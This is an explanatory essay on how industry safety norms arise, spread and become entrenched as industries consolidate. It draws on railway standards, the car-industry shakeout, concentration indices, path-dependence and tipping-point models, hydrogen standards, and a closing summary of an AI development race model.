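# How safety norms form in a young technology industry and become fixed as it consolidates

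## What a safety norm is and what happens when an industry consolidates

A safety norm is a practice for limiting harm that the firms in an industry expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. New technology industries often develop such practices early, when they consist of many small firms and legislatures have paid them little attention. Many of these industries later consolidate, as failures, mergers and the growth of a few leaders leave only a handful of competitors. Some of the early practices disappear during consolidation, while others become rules that no surviving firm can ignore. Railways, steam boilers, chemicals and nuclear power have long histories of this kind, while gene synthesis (making DNA to order) and frontier AI (training the most capable AI models) have short ones.

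### One practice in four forms

The same practice can exist as a norm, a code of conduct, a consensus standard or a law, and the form determines who can change it and what happens to a firm that ignores it. For example, a railway car pulls the next one by a drawbar. If two cars have drawbars at different heights, the coupling between them may slip, and the brakeman who joins them is in greater danger. If railways that exchange freight cars come to expect roughly the same height of each other, they have a safety norm, even if nobody has written it down. If they set it out in a document alongside other practices and pledge to follow the document, they have a code of conduct. A consensus standard gives an exact height, which a committee of interested parties sets under a fixed procedure.

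The norm and the code in this sequence are illustrations, but the last step has happened in practice. Congress authorised the American Railway Association, an industry body, to choose the standard height of freight-car drawbars and report it to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1908, according to *Engineering Rules*, a Yale Journal on Regulation review of JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy's history of standard-setting. Codification, the writing of a voluntary practice into law, is much older than railways. The Carnegie Endowment's *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation* describes how sixteenth-century merchants made their own rules for exchanging money and goods and settling disputes, and how the rulers of the new European states later adopted much of this merchant law.

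Industry associations have long written technical standards for their own convenience, to ease trade and protect the reputation of their products. Codes of conduct are more often written in response to demands from outside the industry. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, after which environmentalists and sympathetic executives drew up environmental principles for companies to adopt. Codes range from detailed prescriptions to little more than statements of principle.

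Standards committees put more weight on procedure. Yates and Murphy describe bodies that try to balance the interests represented, wait for consensus before acting, and expect members to argue from technical merit. They sort the aims of standards into safety, interoperability (whether one maker's parts work with another's) and performance. The Yale Journal on Regulation review observes that fairly few of the efforts they chronicle concern safety. This is because, when parts have to fit, nearly everyone gains more from having some uniform rule than from having the rule that suits them best. Drawbar height is an easy case because a railway that matched its neighbours got both safer couplings and usable cars. A safety practice that doesn't also make parts compatible needs other support. The people it protects may also be absent from the committee. The review notes that workers who operate machinery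 and passengers who ride behind it seldom have their own seats and rely on engineers or large purchasers to speak for them.

When somebody is hurt, American courts give regulations, customs and consensus standards different weight. A firm that breaks a safety regulation has breached its duty to the injured person unless it can offer some explanation, although a firm that obeys the regulation may still lose. Custom counts for less, since neither following competitors' practice nor departing from it proves whether a firm was careful. Massachusetts's highest court set out an early version of this rule in an 1848 railway case. Consensus standards get, at best, about the same weight as custom, and some judges may exclude them as hearsay. The Yale Journal on Regulation review suggests that this undervalues the care that goes into a good standard, though it questions how well standards bodies handle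 safety in particular. Turning a practice into a regulation therefore makes firms more likely to be held liable for departing from it, but does not guarantee protection to those that follow it.

### From many firms to few

In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback published a model of how manufacturing industries mature, which Utterback later restated in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In the first phase, called fluid, products are crude, expensive and varied, often made to order with general-purpose equipment, and neither makers nor users can say exactly what good performance would be. In the transitional phase, as both gain experience, more firms enter and compete on differences between their products. A dominant design may then emerge, a version of the product that forces the rest of the industry to standardise. Utterback's examples include the sealed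 refrigeration unit and the standardised diesel locomotive. In the final phase, called specific, firms compete mainly on price, build large plants around the settled design, and decline in number until a few share the market, which economists call an oligopoly.

Safety practices presumably follow a similar course, though Utterback does not discuss them. An exact rule is hard to write while makers still disagree about what the product should do, and much easier to write once they all make nearly the same thing. But by then the rule has to fit plants and products that firms have already paid for.

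The American car industry is the standard example of a shakeout, a fall in the number of producers. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) traced all 725 commercial producers that entered the industry from 1895 to 1966. Entry peaked at 82 firms in 1907. The number of producers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell, with one brief interruption, to 9 by 1941, even though the market for cars had grown robustly. Ford and General Motors made 38 percent of the industry's output in 1911 and over 60 percent by the 1920s. After 1930, those two and Chrysler made more than 80 percent.

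Why should so many firms fail in a growing market? Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, argued that size itself gives a firm more reason to innovate, and the 2001 paper applies a version of the argument to cars. In the model, firm *i*'s average cost in period *t* is

c_it = c_t − a_i·g(r_it) + ε_it

Here c_t is a cost common to all firms, r_it is what the firm spends on research, g turns that spending into savings at a diminishing rate, a_i is the firm's skill at research, and ε_it is bad luck, which is never less than zero. The saving applies to every unit the firm makes. A method that takes one dollar off the cost of a car saves $1,000 a year for a firm that builds 1,000 cars and $100,000 for one that builds 100,000, so the larger firm can afford to spend far more looking for it. Competitors copy each improvement after one period, which lowers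 everyone's costs, but growing output pushes the price down faster. The margin left to a firm that does little research shrinks until newcomers can no longer enter at a profit. After that, the late and less skilled firms drop out, and the early, skilled ones take over their market share.

Other economists attribute shakeouts to a single event, such as the emergence of a dominant design, which might drive out every firm that had bet on a different one. Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald, in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, trace the shakeout among American tyre makers in the 1920s to one invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, and find that car sales do not seem to explain it. For car makers, survival records favour Klepper's account. If a single event had caused the shakeout, early entrants should have had an advantage when young that faded as they aged. Klepper instead found that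 firms from the earlier and later waves of entry failed at similar rates until about their seventh year, when the earlier entrants began to do better. There is also some doubt about how much "dominant design" explains in general, since Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken, in *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs* (2005), found that researchers used the term in different senses and disagreed about what causes a dominant design.

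Some industries take much longer than others to consolidate. Klepper, in *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, lists cars, tyres, penicillin and television as extreme shakeouts and lasers as the exception. The number of laser makers grew for more than thirty years before it began to fall in the 1990s. A practice in such an industry can go a long time without facing the pressures of consolidation.

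Only about 6 percent of the car firms left the industry through a merger or a purchase by another car maker. Most of the others had no corporate successor in the industry to inherit their habits, so whatever they had learned about building cars safely would have had to spread through imitation or former employees. Klepper counts 145 firms with a founder who had earlier worked for, or started, another car company, and in his model such founders carry over what they learned there. It seems reasonable to suppose that some safety habits spread the same way, though he did not look for them.

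The large firms that survived had also been early developers. Ford entered in 1903, General Motors grew out of firms that dated from 1901 to 1903, and Chrysler descended from an entrant of 1904. All three trace back to the first wave of 219 entrants, nearly all of which were gone by 1966. It is therefore hard to separate the influence of being early from the influence of being large. If a founder adopted a practice in 1903 and the whole industry followed it in 1935, the practice could have spread because the founder's firm was early or because it had become large.

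### Measuring concentration

A count of firms can mislead, because nine producers of equal size make a very different industry from one giant and eight workshops. Economists and competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, measured in percent. Ten equal firms have 10 percent each, so they score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 2,600. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a single firm with the whole market scores the maximum of 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the score converts it into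 an equivalent number of equal firms, so the three-firm market that scores 3,800 is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal firms.

The American agencies treat a market with an index between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, they presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves the market highly concentrated. The Guidelines were still in use in October 2026, when Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) applied them to a hospital sale. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. If two of ten equal firms combine, as in the Minneapolis Fed's *A Widget Example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, to 1,200, which is a significant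 increase but well below the threshold for high concentration.

Klepper's figures put the car industry above that threshold after 1930. Even if the three leaders had split exactly 80 percent of output equally, they alone would have contributed more than 2,100 points, and a less equal split would give a higher number. Merger control would have done little to prevent this, because few firms left the industry by merging.

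The index indicates how few firms would have to agree on a practice, but it is a poor guide to which firms could harm the others. A firm with 1 percent of the market adds only one point to the index, yet an accident at that firm can damage the public trust that all the firms depend on as badly as an accident at the market leader.

### When a norm is entrenched

The Carnegie Endowment reports a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 86.4 percent of 1,000 large Canadian companies had codes that stated their values and principles, while 72.7 percent ran programmes to promote ethical practice. At least one company in eight therefore had a code but no programme. Adoption figures like these don't show how many firms would keep a practice if it became expensive.

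An entrenched norm is one that a firm would find costly to abandon because others enforce it or have built on it. A norm is entrenched, rather than merely popular, if it survives cost pressure, a change of management, and a rival's defection. Drawbar height would pass all three tests. A railway short of money saves nothing by changing the height, since its cars would no longer couple properly with anyone else's. A new president inherits rolling stock built to the existing height. If a competitor chooses another height, most of the inconvenience falls on the competitor.

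A safety custom can be universal in an industry without being fixed. Suppose every firm holds each new product back for an extra month of safety testing, purely by custom. In a bad year, the extra month is an obvious thing to cut. A new chief executive who doubts its value can end it with a memo. A firm that skips it can free ride, reaching customers first while still benefiting from the trust that the others' testing has earned, and the others then have to decide how long to tolerate this.

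These tests apply only when the industry has a bad year or someone stops following the norm. Before either happens, the norm may be entrenched or may have lasted only because nothing has challenged it, and in a young industry with ample funds it can be impossible to tell which. Passing is also a matter of degree, since a practice may survive a mild downturn and give way in a severe one.

Utterback's account of mature factories suggests one way that safety norms become entrenched. Once a production process is tightly integrated, he writes, even a minor change may require changes to related parts of the process and to the product itself, so any change is expensive and usually brings little gain. A safety practice is similarly hard to change once other firms have designed their equipment, contracts or training around it. Legal and commercial enforcement can also keep a practice in place where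 engineering does not. This protection may not last, because firms that keep resisting change while technology and markets move may, Utterback adds, face decline or sudden upheaval.

An entrenched norm can still be a bad one. It may be too weak. In 1932 the federal judge Learned Hand warned that a whole trade can be slow to adopt new safety devices, which is one reason courts do not accept custom as proof of care. A norm may also have been sound when firms adopted it but have since fallen behind the technology. Written regulations are especially prone to this because legislatures and agencies revise them slowly. Or a norm may do harm by shutting out competitors in the name of good practice. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a scheme that gave legal force to industries' own "codes of fair competition", which were largely anti-competitive. The Court appears to have deliberately distinguished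 those codes from the drawbar standard.

There are three main views of who decides which safety norms become fixed. The first is that early developers do, because later firms copy and build on what already exists, which makes the first choices hard to reverse (path dependence). The second is that the large firms left after consolidation decide, because they can keep the practices that suit them and let the others lapse. The third is that outsiders such as insurers, customers, courts and governments decide, because firms will eventually drop a costly practice unless someone else penalizes them for dropping it.

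## The view that early developers set the norms

In an industry only a few years old, a firm that wants to handle a hazard responsibly often has nobody to copy. It has to work out for itself what to test, which customers to refuse and what to write down. Later firms can look at what an existing company does, hire people who have done it and reuse its documents. If copying takes less work than inventing, and each firm that adopts a practice makes it more useful to the next, a small company could set a norm for what later becomes a much larger industry.

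The internet's history supports this view. In 1968 a working group, most of them graduate students, began writing the rules for exchanging data on an American military research network. They had no market share and no legal authority. The body that grew out of the group backed TCP/IP, a method of sending messages in standardised packets, over a competing protocol from the International Organization for Standardization, and the internet still runs on TCP/IP. However, adopting TCP/IP let a network connect with others that used it, and many safety practices offer no such advantage.

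### Where a first practice comes from

Sometimes a founder worries about a hazard before anyone else does, as happened at the small firms that wrote a screening code for gene synthesis and the AI companies that published the first frontier safety policies. A near miss can lead engineers to add a check and keep it. Staff from a cautious profession, such as medicine or aviation, may bring its habits with them.

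A worried customer or insurer can also start a practice. Insurers were reluctant to cover the Palace of Electricity at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, so the organisers hired William Henry Merrill to show that the equipment was safe. Electrical manufacturers then wrote to Merrill asking him to certify their products, and with support from manufacturers and fire insurers he set up a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Merrill started early and with little more than his expertise, but the insurers' reluctance created the demand for his work. It is therefore hard to credit early developers alone, even for some practices that appeared very early.

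The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field become so alike. They attributed it partly to pressure from governments and from other organisations a firm depends on, and partly to imitation. A firm that doesn't know what works tends to copy one that looks successful or respectable. Employees who change jobs carry methods with them, often unintentionally, while consultants and trade associations spread them deliberately. People who trained in the same schools and belong to the same professional bodies also tend to regard the same methods as proper, whoever employs them.

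Imitation and professional ties require no market power, so even a small early developer can spread its norms through them. Its former employees may end up at a dozen competitors, and one respected engineer on a shared committee can draft the text that everyone else edits. But DiMaggio and Powell argue that organisations often copy a practice to look legitimate, whether or not it improves their work. Companies may therefore adopt a safety policy sooner than they adopt the conduct it describes.

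### Increasing returns and path dependence

Imitation can explain how a practice spreads, but a firm that copies easily should also be quick to switch when a better practice appears. Economists explain why it might not with the idea of increasing returns, in which each user of a technology gains more from it as the number of users grows. Alfred Marshall speculated about this in 1890, according to *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist who did most to develop the idea. Marshall expected that in an industry of this kind an early lead would be enough for one firm to win all the customers, though he could not say in advance which firm would get that lead.

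Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, let chance decide. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. One type of adopter, R, naturally prefers A, while the other type, S, prefers B, and the next arrival is equally likely to be either. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs are

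R: a_R + r·n_A from A, or b_R + r·n_B from B

S: a_S + s·n_A from A, or b_S + s·n_B from B

The first term in each payoff is the adopter's own preference, and the second is the benefit of others having chosen the same option. An R-type adopter prefers A but chooses B once B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. An S-type adopter prefers B but chooses A once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s.

Suppose A and B are incompatible formats for reporting accidents. R-type firms value A at 10 and B at 6, S-type firms value them the other way round, and each earlier user of a format adds 1 to its value. Each new firm is equally likely to be either type. At first each firm chooses the format it prefers, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random. If A gets five users ahead, its extra users raise its value to an S-type firm from 6 to 11, compared with 10 for B, ignoring the equal value that the rest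 of the users add to each format. That firm then chooses A, as does every firm after it. One format is certain to get five ahead eventually, after 25 arrivals on average, but this could happen after only five if the first five firms are all the same type.

With slightly different numbers, a worse option can win. Suppose all firms agree that A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each user, while B is worth 7 and gains 2. The first firm chooses A. A is then worth 11 to the second firm, against 7 for B, so it also chooses A, and the gap widens with each firm that follows. But if the first two firms had chosen B, it would have been worth 11 to the third, against 10 for A, and the third and every later firm would have chosen B.

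Arthur concluded that an economy can become locked into a path that is not necessarily efficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that standard taxes or subsidies will not easily change. In the accident-report example, when A is five adoptions ahead, a subsidy of 2 for choosing B would win back the S-type firms. When A is fifty ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 46. Every adoption counts once in this model, whatever the size of the firm, and early adoptions matter most, so the model is probably the best theoretical support for the view that a small early developer can set the norms.

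The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that inefficient lock-in is much rarer than this work suggests. The standard examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape. IIASA, the Austrian institute where Arthur wrote an early version of his paper, says both beat better rivals. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis traced much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard to a wartime US Navy study in which the keyboard's inventor seems to have been involved. A later government test found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that VHS tapes recorded for longer, which buyers cared about.

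Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a known and costly mistake is also a business opportunity. If users would gain more from a better technology than it costs them to switch, its owner can offer them a low introductory price or pay for their retraining, and large buyers can agree to change together. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early events often influence later ones. Sometimes this does no harm, and sometimes people regret a choice only because of something they couldn't have known when they made it. They count a case as a market failure only when people could have done better with what they knew at the time, and they found few convincing examples.

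Defenders of path dependence, including the economic historian Paul David, replied that these remedies require someone who owns the better option or can get users to switch together. Railway gauge is a good test because a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting railways use it, as the economic-history essay *Path Dependence* explains. Nobody owns a gauge, so nobody can recover the cost of moving everyone to a better one.

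The defenders' reply is stronger for safety practices in one respect. The inventor of a better keyboard can sell it to typists, but many of the people who would benefit from a better safety practice are bystanders who buy nothing from the firms. But Arthur's result depends on increasing returns, which many safety practices lack. An extra month of testing does not become cheaper or more useful to a firm because its competitor also waits a month. A common accident-report format does become more useful as other firms adopt it, because they can pool their records, and so does a common test method, because new employees already know it. An early developer is therefore more likely to have a lasting influence if it offers the industry a shared tool than if it sets an example of restraint.

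### How many firms have to follow

Every arrival in Arthur's model has to choose something, but a firm deciding on a safety practice can wait, and it is often sensible to do so until enough competitors have adopted the practice. Granovetter (1978) studied decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using riots as his main example. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

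In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, each firm adopts a practice once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The firm with threshold 0 adopts the practice on its own, perhaps because its founder insists. The firm with threshold 1 follows, which makes two adopters, and so on until all ten have adopted. If the firm with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the practice would stop at the first firm because the next two would both be waiting for a second adopter. An observer who saw only the outcomes would probably describe one industry as responsible and the other as reckless, though they differ in only one firm's threshold.

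In general, if F(x) is the proportion of the group with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the proportion that has joined by time t, then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and joining stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter's own example has 100 people, and he found similar jumps with more natural distributions. With normally distributed thresholds averaging 25, only about six people join as long as the standard deviation stays below roughly 12.2. Just above that value, nearly everyone joins.

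Luck matters too. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half will end with one rioter or none, because nobody is willing to start or nobody is willing to go second. The same calculation for ten firms gives about 48 percent. An early developer's success may therefore depend heavily on whether one other firm happens to be nearly as willing.

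So far every adopter has counted equally. But a firm considering whether to refuse risky customers may care less about how many competitors refuse them than about how much of the market will still serve them. Suppose the ten firms have thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent of the market, and the firm with threshold 0 refuses first.

| Pioneer's market share | Share of each other firm | Share that has adopted, round by round | Firms that adopt |
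|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10%, 20%, 30%, up to 100% | 10 |
| 2% | 10.9% | 2% | 1 |
| 40% | 6.7% | 40%, 67%, 80%, 93%, 100% | 10 |

A pioneer with 2 percent of the market can't by itself sway a firm that waits until 10 percent of the market has adopted a norm. It could still prompt wider adoption if another small firm had a threshold of 2 percent or less, but consolidation makes even that less useful. Suppose three leaders hold 25 percent of the market each and seven small firms share the remaining 25 percent. If each leader waits for 30 percent, none will adopt the norm even after all seven small firms have. If one leader joins the small firms, half the market has adopted the norm and the other two leaders follow.

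Granovetter gave extra weight to friends, not to large firms, and his simulations suggest that unequal influence prevents a full cascade more often than it helps one. When friends counted for more than strangers, the crowd in which everyone would otherwise have rioted most often produced only one rioter. The crowd that had stopped at one rioter under equal influence rarely got beyond five or ten.

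Market share may also be the wrong measure of a firm's influence. Firms unsure how to manage a hazard may look to whichever company understands it best, and that may be a small one. A practice that spreads while the industry still consists of ten similar firms may already be in place at the ones that grow into leaders, though those firms may later drop it. In the simple form of the model, nobody who has joined ever leaves, but Granovetter points out that the process can reverse, with a few departures prompting others.

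### The life cycle of a norm and its tipping point

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a similar sequence among states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which divides the life of a norm into three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct, try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. Many norms never get past this stage. If the entrepreneurs succeed, other states follow in a cascade, mainly because they want to be seen as respectable members of the international community. In the last stage, internalisation, officials and professionals follow the norm out of habit and rarely question it.

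Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of states have accepted the norm. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached roughly that level in May 1997, with some 60 states, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. They also called some states critical because a norm achieves little without them. For a landmine ban, these are the countries that make and use landmines. In an industry, the critical firms would be those whose refusal to adopt a practice defeats its purpose. Those are often the largest firms, though for some hazards they could be any firm willing to supply what the others won't.

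Historical cases can't show whether a minority caused a cascade or merely joined a change that was already coming. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) therefore divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 and varied the size of the minority. In each round, members met in random pairs. Both saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. They could see only their own pair's choices and did not know how large the group was. Even so, every group soon settled on a single name.

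The researchers then added confederates who always gave a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 percent of the population, and on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and a majority adopted the new name in every group. In one matched pair of groups, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

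Centola and colleagues warn that the well-known 25 percent figure is not a universal constant. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) notes that several observations suggest much smaller groups are sufficient. A bigger problem with applying the figure to safety norms is that the subjects chose between names that were equally expensive. They lost money when they failed to match, so once enough people had switched, the rest had a clear incentive to switch too. A safety practice usually costs more than doing without it, however many firms adopt it. The confederates could also persist indefinitely, whereas a firm that bears a cost its competitors avoid may run out of money before they switch.

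In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, published by VoxEU, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler describe their experiment with 54 groups of 20 people. Participants began by preferring one option and gradually came to prefer another. Anyone out of step with the majority paid a penalty, including the first people to switch. In six groups, the payoffs made switching worthwhile only once 43 percent had switched. None of these groups changed, even though nearly everyone eventually wanted to, and the share of people who tried never passed 20 percent. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 30 percent by increasing the benefit of change, or to 23 percent by reducing the penalty, 11 of 12 groups changed.

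Learning what others preferred also helped groups change. With the threshold still at 43 percent, 10 of 12 groups changed after the researchers either told everyone the others' preferences or let them take a poll. This is encouraging for an early developer, since publishing a practice and asking competitors to state their views in public is much easier than changing their payoffs. Shared committees are also useful for more than drafting, because firms there can find out that their competitors would welcome a change too.

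In this experiment, people who switched after the tipping point were better off for doing so, but a firm may do best by skipping a safety practice even if it wants every competitor to adopt it. Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021), in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, analyse this kind of situation using travellers who choose between a two-hour flight and an eight-hour train journey. Purely self-interested travellers fly no matter how many others take the train, so there is no tipping point for them. Others will take the train if enough people do the same, but the number they need rises with the time and money they give up. The same campaign can tip a population, do very little or cause a backlash, depending on how much travellers give up and on the mix of people. This suggests that an early developer's example will spread furthest in a young industry when the practice is inexpensive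 or when competitors care about more than profit.

### Hydrogen and the commercial value of early standards

Much of this difficulty goes away when a practice helps firms sell their product, because each firm then has its own reason to follow it. *Self-Regulation in the Cradle*, a law article on standards in emerging industries, argues that early standards often help in this way, especially where many separate businesses must grow at once. Its main case is hydrogen fuel. Companies won't build hydrogen plants without pipelines and customers, and drivers won't buy hydrogen vehicles without places to refuel them. Published standards let each business plan around the others. They also give investors some certainty, are easier to revise than most laws, and can reassure a public that still associates hydrogen with the Hindenburg.

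The article cites California's experience as a warning. In 2005 the state announced a "Hydrogen Highway" with 50 to 100 fuelling stations by 2010 and 250 in a later phase. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body, did not publish its hydrogen safety code until 2011, and California did not adopt it until 2014. Developers of the first stations therefore had to make their case to permitting officials from scratch each time. The state spent $125 million and got about 50 stations and 9,000 vehicles.

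It is hard to know how much the missing standards mattered. The article acknowledges that the economics were poor, and that drivers were waiting for stations while station operators were waiting for drivers. Standards have since multiplied, with 393 published worldwide by 2022, but carmakers have largely turned to batteries. Early standards may remove one obstacle to growth without creating demand. They may also be less necessary for AI, which, according to the article, is likely to grow with or without them. If so, AI companies have less commercial reason to agree on any.

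The hydrogen case also supports the influence of early standards more strongly than that of early developers. The NFPA dates from the 1890s, when insurers and manufacturers met to reconcile conflicting rules for sprinklers and wiring (the Boston area alone had nine standards for pipe sizes and sprinkler spacing). It used risk models from Sandia, a government laboratory, when it revised the required distances between hydrogen tanks and other structures. Hydrogen companies helped write standards, but much of the work took place in older, better-established organizations.

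Early activity has not produced a settled set of rules either. The American National Standards Institute asked industry for advice on coordinating hydrogen standards, with replies due by 6 March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *ANSI Launches Initiative to Coordinate Hydrogen Standards Development*. ASTM International, the Compressed Gas Association and CSA Group, which all write standards themselves, sponsored the effort. An early developer in such an industry can easily get a practice written down, but that practice may then compete with several others.

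## The view that the surviving large firms set the norms

An early developer may write an industry's first safety code and persuade competitors to copy it, but the firms that survive consolidation decide whether to keep following it. Where several early practices compete, as in the hydrogen industry, the survivors also choose among them.

The benign version of this view is that large firms maintain safety practices because they lose the most when the public stops trusting the industry. If so, practices that prevent conspicuous accidents should last, while practices against slow or hidden harms may not. The critical version is that large firms favour practices because their smaller competitors can't afford them. In that case, an expensive practice may last even if it prevents nothing.

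### Who pays to protect a shared reputation

In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram give several reasons why one firm's accident can damage trust in every firm in its industry. These firms use similar technology and methods, so a failure at one suggests that the others could fail too. Outsiders can't easily tell careful firms from careless ones, and people remember extreme events best. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the whole energy industry's reputation fell by 25 percent.

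A good reputation benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to maintain it. Lenox, Andrew King and Michael Barnett called this shared reputation the "reputation commons". Investors seem to see the connection between firms too, since they marked down other chemical companies after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. A careful firm can't easily escape its competitors' reputation by publishing its own safety record. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) argues that outsiders can do little with one company's figures unless its competitors publish comparable ones. Activists may also attack a company simply because it is large and well known.

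Suppose a scandal would cost an industry $1 billion, divided in proportion to market share. A firm with 40 percent of the market would lose $400 million, and one with 2 percent would lose $20 million. If a $100 million safety programme were certain to prevent the scandal, the large firm would come out $300 million ahead by paying for the whole programme. The small firm may fear the scandal just as much, since it would lose the same proportion of its business. But acting alone would mean spending $100 million to save $20 million, whereas if the large firm pays, the small one gets the protection free.

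The economist Mancur Olson (1965) developed the general form of this argument and restated it in *collective action* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary. A group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, because each member gets the benefit whether or not it contributes. But a member that wants the benefit much more than the others do may provide some of it alone, and the others then have no reason to add more. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and found it in military alliances and cartels, where the largest members tended to bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

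The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to fit this view. According to Lenox, its leaders tended to be large companies that concentrated on chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont. Small firms, and firms that made few chemicals, were more likely to stay out and benefit from the leaders' efforts. Lenox thinks the programme would probably have collapsed if the leaders had left, whereas outsiders hardly noticed the small firms' absence.

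However, as Yue and Ingram point out, an industry can sometimes improve its reputation without changing how it behaves, whereas a fishery recovers only if people catch fewer fish. If $30 million of advertising would calm the public as effectively as the $100 million safety programme, the large firm has a financial reason to buy the advertising instead. The benign version therefore works best where outsiders would eventually notice the difference between the two, for instance because accidents are hard to hide.

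### Why a few firms can agree more easily

The large firm in the example paid alone because the programme was certain to work. If the programme instead reduced the chance of the scandal by 15 percentage points, it would save the industry $150 million on average. That is still more than its $100 million cost, but a firm with 40 percent of the market would save only $60 million. No firm would pay for it alone, so the firms would have to share the cost.

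If the industry consists of two equal firms, each can pay $50 million and save $75 million. Each knows that the programme will fail if it refuses to pay, so both have good reason to reach an agreement. With fifty equal firms, each would pay $2 million and save $3 million. But a firm that drops out leaves a gap of only $2 million, and the others may well go ahead without it, so every firm has an incentive to drop out. This is Olson's main reason for expecting small groups to cooperate where large ones fail.

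A small group can also check on its members more easily. Three firms that monitor one another directly form three pairs, while fifty firms form 1,225. An industry body can reduce the work by inspecting each member itself, as the New York Clearing House Association did for commercial banks in Manhattan. The association was founded in 1853 to settle payments between banks, and it later also dealt with panics, in which one bank's failure could frighten the depositors of the rest.

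The clearing house had 50 to 60 members while it regulated the market. Members kept high reserves and reported their condition every week, and the association could audit their books at any time. In a panic, they could borrow loan certificates from it and use them instead of cash to settle with each other. Borrowers paid 6 to 10 percent interest to the lending banks, which rewarded banks with ample reserves and discouraged the others from borrowing needlessly. A bank that refused to share the burden risked expulsion. Yue and Ingram report that membership reduced a bank's failure rate by 56 percent, after adjusting for which banks joined. Failures also fell among Manhattan's commercial banks as a whole.

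This is good evidence that an industry can police a shared reputation, but it also suggests that more matters than the number of firms. Fifty banks are far too many to be an oligopoly, but they worked in one city, understood each other's assets and already met to clear payments. Three multinationals with plants on four continents might find it harder to check on each other.

Firms that can agree on a safety programme can also agree on prices, at their customers' expense. Olson explains both kinds of agreement by the same logic, and notes that Adam Smith observed in 1776 that trades employing few people combined most easily.

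### A race with fewer competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a different reason to expect more caution from a few firms than from many. It models a race to build the first powerful AI system, but notes that the model also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success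 as no better than a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is δ*se*/μ. But the team was going to win with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by δ, at an expected cost of δ/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

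s = μ/(e·n)

If μ is at least *e·n*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, teams choose less safety as their number grows, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

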